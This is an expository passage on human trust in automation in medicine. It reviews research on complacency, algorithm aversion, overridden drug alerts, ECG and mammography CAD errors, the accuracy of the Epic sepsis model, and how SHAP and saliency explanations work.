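Neville Moray objected to the idea of complacency on the grounds that checking a reliable machine takes attention away from other tasks. The best strategy may therefore be to check it rarely and accept that some failures will go unnoticed. MITRE (2021) quotes a definition of complacency that requires an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state", but a missed failure does not prove that the assumption was unjustified. To show complacency, researchers must establish how often a sensible person would have checked, given the machine's reliability and the demands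 of other tasks. A nurse with six patients who misses one silent failure of the sepsis software may have divided her attention as well as anybody could.

Complacency and automation bias can also occur separately in practice, even if both depend on attention. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues gave people repeated correct advice, followed by a first failure in which the advice was either wrong or missing. They used wrong advice to test for automation bias and missing advice to test for complacency.

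### Three layers of trust

Lee and See's model explained how trust in a machine develops, but explained less about why two people might trust the same machine differently. Hoff and Bashir (2015) addressed that question in *Trust in automation: Integrating empirical evidence on factors that influence trust*, a systematic review of 127 experimental studies from January 2002 to June 2013. They used these studies to divide trust into dispositional, situational and learned layers.

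Dispositional trust, like the propensity to trust in Mayer and colleagues' model, is a person's general tendency to trust. It may vary with culture, age and personality, but it is fairly stable over time. A strong tendency to trust does not necessarily lead to misuse. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of potential complacency detected 53.4 percent of automation failures when the automation's reliability was constant, compared with 18.7 percent for those who scored low. Lee and See suggested that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine, though they called for more research.

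Situational trust depends on external circumstances, such as the difficulty of the task, the workload and the risk, and on internal ones, such as mood, self-confidence and knowledge of the subject. It can change within an hour. A doctor may trust the same sepsis software more on an unfamiliar ward than on her own. Experience affects situational trust indirectly, for example by making her more confident in her own judgment.

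Learned trust comes from knowledge of the machine and of others like it, and changes most with experience. Hoff and Bashir divided it into the trust people have before they first use the machine, which depends partly on its reputation, and the trust they develop during use. Lee and See report that when automation was unreliable at first, people still trusted and used it less after it improved. If a hospital introduces sepsis software before it works properly, staff may still trust and use it less after the manufacturer has fixed it.

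Hoff and Bashir also identified conditions that affect how closely reliance follows trust, such as how free people are to decide whether to use the machine. If a hospital requires a blood test after every sepsis alert, the number of tests is a poor measure of how much the staff trust the software.

The review has remained influential, partly because it accounts for the setting in which technology is used. Pak et al. (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, considered it the most detailed framework on how trust might differ between kinds of technology. They also noted that no earlier study had compared trust across domains, which makes it risky to assume that a result from a cockpit holds on a hospital ward. The review's layers classify influences on trust better than they predict how those influences combine. Kraus, Scholz and colleagues (2019), in *The more you know*,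 an experiment on automated driving, wrote that researchers still did not fully understand how trust develops and changes during use.

### Algorithm aversion

Learned trust can fall too far after an error. Lee and See had already cited evidence that people who expect automation to be perfect may stop using it when they find it is not. In the same research, people were more likely to reject help from a machine than from a person, even though they said they preferred the machine.

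Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this problem in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Their five studies used forecasting tasks, such as predicting how well business students would perform. Participants first saw forecasts by a statistical model, a person, both or neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's future forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model's performance were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the person. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a human forecaster who made similar mistakes.

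People can reasonably trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake, especially if they expected it to be perfect. The participants went wrong by choosing a forecaster who was worse than the model. A good choice therefore requires people to judge the alternative correctly, as well as to have calibrated trust in the model.

Experiments on algorithm aversion and automation bias differ in what participants could see, which may explain why their findings seem contradictory. Dietvorst and colleagues showed participants the model's errors, whereas people in a typical experiment on automation bias follow wrong advice because they do not notice the error. The same doctor could follow the sepsis software too readily until she learns of a serious mistake, and then ignore it too often. Clinicians also may not find out for days whether advice was correct, if they find out at all, so they have fewer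 chances to develop this aversion than Dietvorst's participants had.

Later research showed that the aversion has limits. In 2018 the same three researchers reported that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that lay people often gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This result is compatible with the earlier finding of aversion, because participants had generally not seen the algorithm make mistakes. The preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters discounted the algorithm's advice more than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

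None of these tasks affected a patient. The results show that people have no fixed dislike of algorithms, but we can't predict from them how a doctor will respond after software contributes to a death.

### Institutions, patients and changing systems

Most of these models describe one person and one machine. Lee and See included organisations and culture in theirs, but acknowledged that very little research had examined how these affect trust in automation. In a hospital, managers choose the software, set the threshold for an alert and decide whether staff may ignore it. A doctor can have well-calibrated trust and still have to follow a protocol that relies on the software too much. Clinicians may also trust a product because they assume their hospital has tested it, so their trust depends on the quality of that testing.

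These models also largely omit patients. They describe the operator's trust, and in a cockpit the pilot shares the danger with the passengers. A doctor who accepts a wrong sepsis alert may face blame, but the patient receives the unnecessary drugs. The patient may not know that software was involved and had no chance to decide whether to trust it.

Lee and See did allow for machines whose capability changes, through poor maintenance or changes in the environment. They expected people to adjust their trust as they observed the results. This is difficult when the manufacturer updates the software without changing how it looks, or when the patients on a ward change. Suppose an update reduces the sepsis software's accuracy on the surgical ward from 90 percent to 70 percent, and a doctor sees two alerts a week. After five weeks, she would expect about three false alerts in ten instead of one.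 But even if nothing had changed, she would have about a 7 percent chance of seeing at least three, so she could easily dismiss them as bad luck. The hospital, which has the records of every doctor's alerts, could detect the change much sooner.

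## 1999 to 2017: ignored alerts and over-followed advice in hospitals

By the late 1990s, software was advising doctors as they made decisions. Prescribing systems warned of dangerous drug combinations. Electrocardiogram (ECG) machines, which record the heart's electrical activity, printed a diagnosis beside the trace, and computer-aided detection (CAD) programs marked suspicious regions on mammograms. Doctors dismissed most of the drug warnings, but in experiments they often followed wrong advice about diagnoses and images.

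Wong and colleagues class ignored alerts as under-trust and reliance on CAD as over-trust. This division is too simple, because doctors often have good reason to dismiss an alert, and a doctor who ignores a program's alerts may still depend on it to warn her.

### How a drug alert fires

When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the software checks it against the patient's medication list, using a database of drug pairs that can cause harm together. If it finds such a pair, it shows an alert. The doctor can then cancel the order, change it, or override the alert by confirming the order anyway.

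A simple rule of this kind checks only whether both drugs are on the list. It may not account for whether one of them is a skin cream, whether the patient has taken both for years, or whether a specialist is already monitoring the drug's level in the blood. The software therefore warns about many safe orders. Its specificity, the share of safe orders that produce no alert, is low.

Heleen van der Sijs led an electronic ordering system project at the Erasmus medical centre in Rotterdam. In her doctoral thesis, *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2009), she recalls that by 2003 doctors were complaining about useless alerts and admitting that they often confirmed orders without reading them. Researchers call it alert fatigue when alerts take up so much of a doctor's time and mental energy that she starts to ignore even the important ones.

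Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed 17 publications in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, nine of which gave figures. With few exceptions, doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of alerts. But they did not treat every warning alike. At one hospital, they overrode only 27 percent of alerts for serious overdoses.

Larger studies found similar rates. McKnight's, a trade publication, reported that in 2006 nearly 3,000 doctors in three American states overrode more than 90 percent of drug interaction alerts and 77 percent of drug allergy alerts. The rates have stayed high since. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a more recent hospital study, found that doctors overrode 92 percent of 7,098 interaction alerts.

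### Why most alerts are false

Serious interactions are rare, so drug alerts have the base-rate problem that Parasuraman and Riley identified in alarms. Suppose doctors enter 10,000 orders, of which 20 would seriously harm the patient through an interaction. If the software warns about 18 of those and about 10 percent of the safe orders, doctors see 18 real alerts and 998 false ones, so only about one alert in 56 is real. At 20 seconds per alert, they spend more than five and a half hours reading all 1,016 to prevent 18 injuries.

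The assumed number of alerts is not extreme. The systems in van der Sijs and colleagues' review produced between 11 and 36 alerts per 100 orders.

In this example, a doctor who made the right decision every time would override 998 of the 1,016 alerts, or 98 percent, so a high override rate is poor evidence of carelessness. Van der Sijs and colleagues mention a proposal that doctors should override no more than 40 percent of alerts, and note that it came with no explanation. To meet that target without overriding a real alert, the doctors in the example could receive at most 12 false alerts in 10,000 orders.

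Doctors would hardly notice if the software got better at detecting dangerous orders, because even if it caught all 20, only one alert in 51 would be real. With detection unchanged, cutting false alerts to 1 percent of safe orders would make about one alert in seven real.

When many alerts are false alarms, doctors get used to dismissing them, because confirming an order without reading the alert saves time and the patient is nearly always fine. At one Boston hospital, the override rate for some allergy alerts rose from about half to nearly three quarters over five years. Repetition also seems to matter. According to *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care*, the odds that a doctor would accept an interaction alert were 97 percent lower if the patient had taken the drug before. That could be fatigue or sound judgment, since if a patient has already tolerated a combination, that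 is some evidence that it is safe for him.

In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008) asked doctors and hospital pharmacists about 24 alerts that doctors often overrode. They concluded that switching these alerts off across a whole hospital was problematic, because doctors differed in what they knew about the drugs and departments differed in how they monitored patients. A surgeon, for example, may learn something from an alert that a kidney specialist doesn't need. The same Rotterdam group also added a level of seriousness to the text of each alert, which left doctors better informed, but they overrode alerts more often.

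### When overriding is correct

Doctors are right to override an alert that is based on wrong information, such as an out-of-date medication list. They can also be right to override an accurate warning about combining two drugs if the patient needs both, there is no good alternative, and the doctor can watch for side effects. Conversely, a doctor who cancels a necessary drug because of an alert can harm the patient.

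Van der Sijs and colleagues therefore distinguish appropriate alerts from useful ones. An alert is appropriate if it is correct and current for the patient, even if the doctor doesn't need the information. This explains why reviewers in two studies classed 36.5 and 39 percent of alerts as false, a far smaller share than in the example above. The reviewers judged whether the alert was accurate, while the test in the example is whether the order would cause serious harm.

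In a primary care study in the review, doctors overrode 94 percent of alerts. Expert reviewers examined the overrides of valid alerts and agreed with the doctor's decision in 95.6 percent of cases. Two studies looked for preventable harm after overrides. One found it in 0.8 percent of cases and the other found none.

Some overrides are harder to defend. In a New York hospital, doctors overrode 48 percent of the correct alerts about wrong doses for patients with kidney disease. In a British survey, 22 percent of general practitioners admitted overriding drug interaction alerts without checking them. *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug–drug interaction alerts* (Grizzle, Mahmood and Ko, 2007) found that 53 percent of prescribers gave no clinical justification, although they may just have been in a hurry to close the alert.

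These figures fit what Lee and See call poor resolution better than they fit general under-trust. A doctor who thinks that one alert in 56 matters may be perfectly calibrated, but if all the alerts look the same, she cannot tell which one it is.

### Relying on silence

The same doctor has much better reason to trust the software when it gives no warning. In the example, 8,984 orders produce no alert, and only two of them are dangerous. An order that produces no alert is about one-ninth as likely to cause serious harm as an unscreened order. Over time, she may learn to dismiss the alerts and to assume that a drug is safe when there is no alert.

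Both habits can develop in one system. Prescribers in *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers* complained of excessive, distracting alerts but also noted a risk of relying too much on the software. Van der Sijs and colleagues add that doctors may override alerts because they expect the pharmacy to catch any mistake, even where no pharmacist checks every order.

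The absence of an alert is only as reliable as the database behind the software. Van der Sijs and colleagues cite a test of pharmacy software on 16 clinically important drug interactions. The software's sensitivity, the share of real hazards that produce an alert, ranged from 44 to 88 percent. At 44 percent, it would miss more than half of the dangerous drug pairs, and the doctor would see no indication on the screen that it had missed them.

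### Diagnostic software and ECGs

Diagnostic programs give advice only when a doctor consults them. The doctor enters a patient's symptoms and test results and receives a ranked list of possible diseases. Most early studies measured only how often the program was right. *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999) measured how using the programs affected doctors' own diagnoses.

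The study's 216 participants were senior doctors, residents (doctors in specialist training) and final-year medical students at three American medical centres. Each listed possible diagnoses for nine difficult cases, first alone and then with one of two programs, ILIAD or Quick Medical Reference. The correct diagnosis appeared on 39.5 percent of the lists before using the program and 45.4 percent afterwards, with students gaining the most.

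The modest net gain was the difference between larger changes in both directions. In 232 cases (12.0 percent), doctors listed the correct diagnosis only after the consultation. In 117 cases (6.0 percent), they had listed it before the consultation but dropped it afterwards.

Some of these changes might have happened without the software, since participants were considering each case a second time and no comparison group did so unaided. But a second look alone seems unlikely to explain why doctors dropped so many correct diagnoses. The experiment also shows how averages can hide overreliance, because the rise from 39.5 to 45.4 percent, seen alone, would suggest that the software had only helped.

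ECG readings allow a more direct test because the computer gives one answer, which is either right or wrong. In *Computer decision support as a source of interpretation error*, Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003) had internal medicine residents interpret ECGs with and without the computer's reading. The residents correctly identified 55.4 percent of the findings determined by cardiologists when they had the computer's reading, and 48.9 percent without it.

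Correct computer readings raised the residents' accuracy on ECGs from 53.1 to 68.1 percent. Wrong readings lowered it from 56.7 to 48.3 percent, though that drop could have been due to chance. The clearest evidence of overreliance is that residents made the same mistake as the computer 67.7 percent of the time when they could see its wrong reading, compared with 34.6 percent when they could not. About half of these shared mistakes would therefore have happened anyway, because the residents found the same ECGs difficult, and the rest were probably due to seeing the computer's reading.

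A wrong computer reading can also affect treatment without changing how a doctor interprets the trace. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, gave some residents an ECG with a wrong computer reading and others the same ECG without the reading. The two groups interpreted the trace similarly, but 30 percent of those who saw the wrong reading recommended a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10 percent of the others. The study used only one ECG, so the size of the effect may differ for other ECGs. The result suggests that experiments can underestimate the harm if they score only the interpretation.

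Similar errors reach patients. In a Swedish region, *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined 988 primary care patients whose ECG software had reported one of these two heart rhythm disorders. The software was wrong about 89 of them. Doctors corrected most of the errors but left 36 uncorrected, and 12 patients received unnecessary drugs to prevent blood clots. It is unclear how many of the 36 the doctors would have misread without the software.

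Some clinicians express a very low opinion of this software. Several interviewees in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* said their teachers had told them to ignore its readings. Following this advice protects against wrong readings, but Tsai and colleagues' residents would have missed the gain of 15 percentage points they got from correct ones.

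### Cancers that CAD did not mark

Radiologists were supposed to read a mammogram themselves before looking at the CAD marks. Used that way, CAD should only add to the cancers they find. It can make them miss a cancer only if they search less carefully because they expect the marks, or if they dismiss something suspicious because CAD didn't mark it.

Alberdi and colleagues (2004) tested for such errors in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. Twenty readers in Britain examined 60 sets of mammograms with CAD, and 19 others examined the same sets without it. Thirty sets contained cancer, and the researchers deliberately included many cancers that CAD had failed to mark or marked in the wrong place. For the unmarked cancers, readers with CAD correctly recalled the woman for further tests 21 percent of the time, compared with 46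 percent for readers without it.

These cancers were difficult, and even readers without CAD missed them more often than not. That difficulty does not explain why readers with CAD did so much worse. The two groups were different people, so part of the gap may reflect differences in skill. The result also does not show whether CAD caused more missed cancers overall, because the test set contained far more CAD failures than a normal day's screening would.

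The effect may depend on the reader's skill. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo et al., 2013) reanalysed a British trial in which 50 readers read the same cases with and without CAD. For the 44 readers who were less good at telling cancers from normal tissue, CAD raised detection of the easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points. For the six best readers, it lowered detection of the difficult ones by 14.5 points. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern makes sense. Good readers find most of the easy cancers without CAD, so they gain little from it, and they have more to lose if they defer to it on the hard ones.

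### CAD in everyday screening

Two large American studies examined what happened when clinics used CAD routinely. One of them, *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton and colleagues, 2007), analysed about 429,000 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which introduced CAD during the study. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2 to 87.2 percent, so radiologists recalled about 30 more of every 1,000 healthy women. The biopsy rate rose by almost 20 percent. The cancer detection rate barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. Sensitivity rose from 80.4 to 84.0 percent, but that change could have been due to chance.

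The radiologists in that study were new to CAD and mostly read film, so they might have improved with practice and digital images. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared about 496,000 digital mammograms read with CAD and 130,000 read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3 percent with CAD and 87.3 percent without, and specificity was 91.6 and 91.4 percent. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way.

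These studies are strong evidence that CAD, as American clinics then used it, did not make screening more accurate. They are much weaker evidence about trust, because neither recorded how radiologists responded to individual marks. CAD would show no benefit if radiologists ignored all of its marks, which would be pure under-reliance. It would also show no benefit if they found ten extra cancers by following good marks but missed ten others because CAD had not marked them, which would involve serious overreliance.

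The extra recalls in Fenton and colleagues' study are consistent with radiologists following false marks. Lehman and colleagues found that 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without CAD had 47 percent lower odds of detecting a cancer with it. Omission errors could explain this, but so could differences between the clinics where they used CAD and those where they did not, since nobody assigned the mammograms at random. Alberdi and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about reliance than these two large studies, which are more useful for deciding whether a clinic should buy the software.

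### Electronic prescribing with wrong alerts

Alerts that doctors usually dismiss can still mislead them. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, David Lyell and colleagues gave nine prescribing tasks to each of 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree. Every task included one drug that was dangerous for that patient. The students had no decision support for three tasks and correct alerts for three. In the other three, the software gave no alert for the dangerous drug and a false one for a safe drug. The researchers told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check them against the on-screen drug reference.

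| | No decision support | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student prescribed the dangerous drug | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Student withheld a safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The false alerts raised the rate of commission errors by 56.9 percentage points, about twice the increase in omission errors from the missing alerts. These students took alerts far more seriously than the doctors in the override studies. Most had no training in electronic prescribing, they had not spent years dismissing false alerts, and every correct alert concerned a drug they should not have prescribed. Experienced doctors would probably make fewer commission errors, if only because they would override more alerts, but their experience of false alerts would not protect them from omission errors when the software failed to show an alert.

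Besides relying on the software too much in some tasks, the students relied on it too little in others. In 8.3 percent of the tasks with correct alerts, they overrode the alert and prescribed the dangerous drug, often explaining that the patient needed treatment for the condition or usually took that dose.

### The effort of checking

Two systematic reviews examined how general these errors were. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) covered 74 studies from healthcare and other fields. Its pooled analysis of four healthcare studies found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent compared with no advice. This increase is relative, so if doctors would make 40 wrong decisions in 100 without advice, they would make about 50 with wrong advice. The review also linked the bias to users' trust, confidence, thinking style and experience with the task.

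In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) asked what kind of task produces automation bias. Radiologists and residents in the healthcare experiments often had only one task and still followed wrong advice, although researchers had mostly believed that the bias occurs when people have several tasks at once, as the attention account would predict. They found that these single tasks typically involved diagnosis and were hard to check. They call this difficulty "verification complexity" and argue that the bias grows with the mental effort a decision requires, including the effort of checking.

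A false alert takes much less work to detect than a missing one. To check a drug interaction alert, a doctor looks up one pair of drugs, but to check that the software has not missed an interaction among eight drugs, she must consider 28 pairs. In mammography, a radiologist can check a mark by looking at one spot. To check that CAD has missed nothing, she must read the whole image, as she would have done without it.

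The argument also explains experiments in which each check was easy. Skitka's students only had to glance at a gauge, but they were doing several tasks at once. If the effort of these tasks adds up, as Lyell and Coiera suggest, a person with many easy checks can be as likely to skip one as a person with a single difficult check.

So far, though, the support comes mainly from comparing studies that also differ in other ways. Lyell and Coiera acknowledge that researchers report automation bias inconsistently and that few studies tested it statistically against unaided work. The prescribing experiment tested the idea directly by including some tasks with three drugs and others with eight. The students were no more prone to automation bias in the longer tasks. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because the longer tasks may not have been much harder. Without decision support, the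 students missed the dangerous drug about as often in short tasks as in long ones.

There is better evidence that software reduces checking. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) found that participants spent a smaller share of their time on the drug references when they had decision support. When the software was wrong, those who checked less made more errors. In some experiments, though, people opened all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice. Checking also uses up the time that the software was meant to save.

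### Whether the advice helps on balance

Software whose wrong advice causes many errors can still be worth having if it is right often enough. If we count both kinds of error equally, students in the prescribing experiment made 56.5 errors per 100 tasks without decision support, 13.6 with correct alerts and 142.1 with wrong ones. The total can exceed 100 because each task allowed two errors. By a rough calculation from these figures, the software would reduce errors as long as it was wrong in fewer than a third of tasks.

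If the software were wrong in 10 percent of tasks, students would make about 26 errors per 100 tasks, less than half as many as they would alone. But more than half of those errors would occur in the tasks where the software was wrong. People may also rely more on software that is wrong less often, but even if students followed every wrong output, they would make only about 32 errors per 100 tasks.

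The calculation counts a dangerous prescription and an unnecessarily withheld drug as equally bad, though they often are not. It also assumes doctors respond to correct alerts as these students did. If doctors override most alerts, much of the benefit disappears, while the risk from alerts that fail to appear remains.

Experienced doctors have also gained on balance. In an experiment Goddard and colleagues reported in 2014, British general practitioners chose drugs for hypothetical patients before and after seeing advice that was right 70 percent of the time. They changed from a wrong answer to a right one in 13.1 percent of cases and from right to wrong in 5.2 percent. Results from working hospitals can be even better. Van der Sijs cites an American study in which electronic ordering cut unintercepted serious medication errors by 86 percent. The hospital achieved this only after four and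 a half years of measuring errors and adjusting the software.

CAD was different because clinics had no measurable gain to offset the additional recalls. Even where there is a clear gain, bad advice usually harms different patients from the ones good advice helps. In Friedman and colleagues' experiment, doctors lost the correct diagnosis in 117 cases they had got right on their own.

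## 2016 to 2024: learned models and the hope that explanations would earn trust

Earlier prescription checkers followed rules that people had written. From about 2016, researchers and software companies increasingly used models that learn from data. Developers give such a model thousands of past cases with the right answers, and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match those answers as closely as possible. A model that classifies medical images may contain millions of these numbers, and a doctor can't read them as rules.

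Learned models could do things that written rules could not, such as classifying a photograph of a mole, but clinicians had fewer ways to tell when a model was wrong. Many researchers hoped that explanations would solve this problem by letting doctors judge the reasons for a model's output before deciding whether to follow it.

### Why a good record became weaker evidence

Even the developers of a learned model may know only how often it was right on the cases they tested. The model may have learned a pattern that holds in one hospital but not in another. For example, if a hospital uses a portable machine to X-ray patients who are too ill to leave their beds, a model trained there could learn to recognise the machine's images and rate them as likely pneumonia. It would do well in that hospital because those patients have pneumonia more often, but it would give many false alarms in a hospital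 that uses portable machines for nearly everybody.

A learned model's accuracy can also shift for more ordinary reasons, such as differences in which patients a hospital admits or how often its doctors order a blood test. A hospital that buys a model often has only a record of its accuracy somewhere else.

Jermutus, Kneale and colleagues (2022), in *Influences on User Trust in Healthcare Artificial Intelligence*, note that a model which keeps learning may give different outputs for the same input, and that a doctor may have to justify a decision to others without knowing what the model's output was based on. When they searched in November 2019 for empirical studies of what influences users' trust in healthcare AI, only three met their criteria. The studies reported explainability as one influence, but three studies were a small basis for expecting it to improve clinical decisions.

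### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems supplied software to 56 percent of American hospitals and health systems in 2021. In 2018 it had released a model that updates each patient's sepsis score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before anyone outside the company had evaluated it adequately. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

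The Michigan team's main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the team found 0.63.

The model generated alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18 percent. Only 843 of those patients, about one in eight, had sepsis. The model missed another 1,709, or 67 percent of patients with sepsis. Patients without an alert were only slightly less likely to have sepsis than patients overall (5.4 percent compared with 6.6 percent, calculated from Wong, Otles and colleagues' figures). The model did identify 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics, but only about one for every 38 patients with an alert.

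Epic's figures differed largely because it defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. The tool's first version also used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who ordered antibiotics and then saw the score rise could take the rise as independent support for her suspicion of sepsis, even though it partly reflected her own order.

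Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition of sepsis that was not the clinically meaningful one. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, AUCs in external evaluations of the model ranged from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83. Differences in method may explain some of that range, but no hospital could safely assume that another's result would apply to its own patients.

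The model was proprietary, which was a bigger problem than its complexity. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first version as a regression with fixed coefficients, which multiplies each input by a set weight and adds up the results. Anyone with the weights could calculate a score by hand. Singh called for more open-source models that outsiders could easily test.

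Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital system can tune on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues evaluated it on 227,091 hospital encounters. It did better than the first version at all four health systems, but the same score still corresponded to different likelihoods of sepsis at different sites.

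| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Correct alerts at that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

At these thresholds, a score of 30 would trigger an alert in Michigan and Oregon but not at Emory or MetroHealth. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts was correct than in Oregon because sepsis was less than a third as common among its patients. A doctor who moved between these hospitals would have to relearn how much to trust the product. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using its first version.

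### How heat maps and feature scores work

Explainable AI (XAI) became an organised field in 2016, when DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, started a programme to fund it. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, note that the programme's central goal was users' trust. They also credit the European Union's data protection law, adopted that year, with making explanation a matter of legal compliance. Most of the new methods were post-hoc, meaning they left the model unchanged and used a separate calculation to describe its output.

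For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, a coloured overlay on the picture. In one method, software calculates how much the model's score would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker, then colours the pixels with the largest effect. A radiologist might see a red patch over the lower left lung and infer that the model's pneumonia score depends on that area.

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is a common method for explaining predictions made from patient records. It divides a prediction among the inputs, using a game theory rule for sharing a payout fairly among players. Suppose a sepsis model uses only temperature and lactate, a substance that often builds up in the blood during severe infection. The average patient's predicted risk is 5 percent. For one patient, the model would predict 13 percent given only her lactate, 9 percent given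 only her temperature, and 25 percent given both. How much each input adds depends on which comes first, so SHAP averages over the two possible orders, attributing 12 percentage points of the increase to lactate and 8 to temperature.

| Order | Lactate adds | Temperature adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 8 points (5 to 13) | 12 points (13 to 25) |
| Temperature first | 16 points (9 to 25) | 4 points (5 to 9) |
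| Average | 12 points | 8 points |

The contributions always add up to the prediction, as in 5 + 12 + 8 = 25. Ten inputs can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so software usually uses approximations or mathematical shortcuts.

The 12 points for lactate show how the model responds to this patient's lactate, not whether lactate is a good sign of sepsis in her case. The contributions would still add up if the model had learned a false pattern. Similarly, a saliency map can show that a patch of lung affected the score, but not whether the model was responding to an infection, an old scar or a fault in the image.

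An explanation can help a doctor judge when to trust a model only if it describes the model accurately and wrong outputs tend to come with worse reasons than right ones. The doctor must also be able to recognise a bad reason and have time to look for one. A plausible reason for a wrong output may make her more likely to follow that output than if she had been given no explanation.

### How doctors responded to wrong advice

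Researchers first had to establish how doctors respond to learned models that make mistakes. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl and colleagues (2020) asked clinicians to diagnose skin lesions with and without a model's help. HealthExec reports that 302 raters from 41 countries took part, including 169 board-certified dermatologists. When the software gave a probability for each possible diagnosis, accuracy rose from 63.6 to 77.0 percent, and the least experienced raters gained the most.

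The researchers had first planned only to compare ways of presenting the advice. In *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, they recall that suggestions from reviewers and the journal's editor helped them widen the study, which came to include a "rogue" AI. Its faulty advice misled clinicians at every level, including experts, through the same display that had helped them when the model was good.

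In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) asked whether doctors treat a machine's advice differently from a colleague's. They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each case came with written advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half the participants believed it came from an AI system.

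Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, but the label made no significant difference to how accurately they diagnosed the patients. Their attitude differed from their behavior, as Lee and See's definitions allow, so a survey of their opinions would have predicted their reliance badly. The accuracy of the advice mattered far more than its label. Radiologists did 40 percent better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other doctors did 38 percent better.

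Gaube and colleagues called doctors "susceptible" if they gave the wrong diagnosis whenever the advice was wrong, which applied to 28 percent of radiologists and 42 percent of the other doctors. But each doctor saw only two such cases. If every radiologist had an even chance of error on each case, 25 percent would have got both wrong and 25 percent both right. In the study, 28 percent got both wrong and 28 percent got both right, so the result is weak evidence that some radiologists are consistently more susceptible than others. Some of these errors might also have happened without the advice, since nobody diagnosed the cases unaided.

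In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists' accuracy was about 80 percent when a simulated AI system's suggestions were right and as little as 20 percent when they were wrong. The experiment included no readings without AI, so these figures don't show that AI lowered accuracy, though people often quote them that way.

In the 2025 study *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, both with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. The study is small, but it supports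 the difference by experience that Dratsch and colleagues found. It also adds a comparison with unaided readings of the same scans, which rules out difficult images as the explanation.

### Adding reasons to the advice

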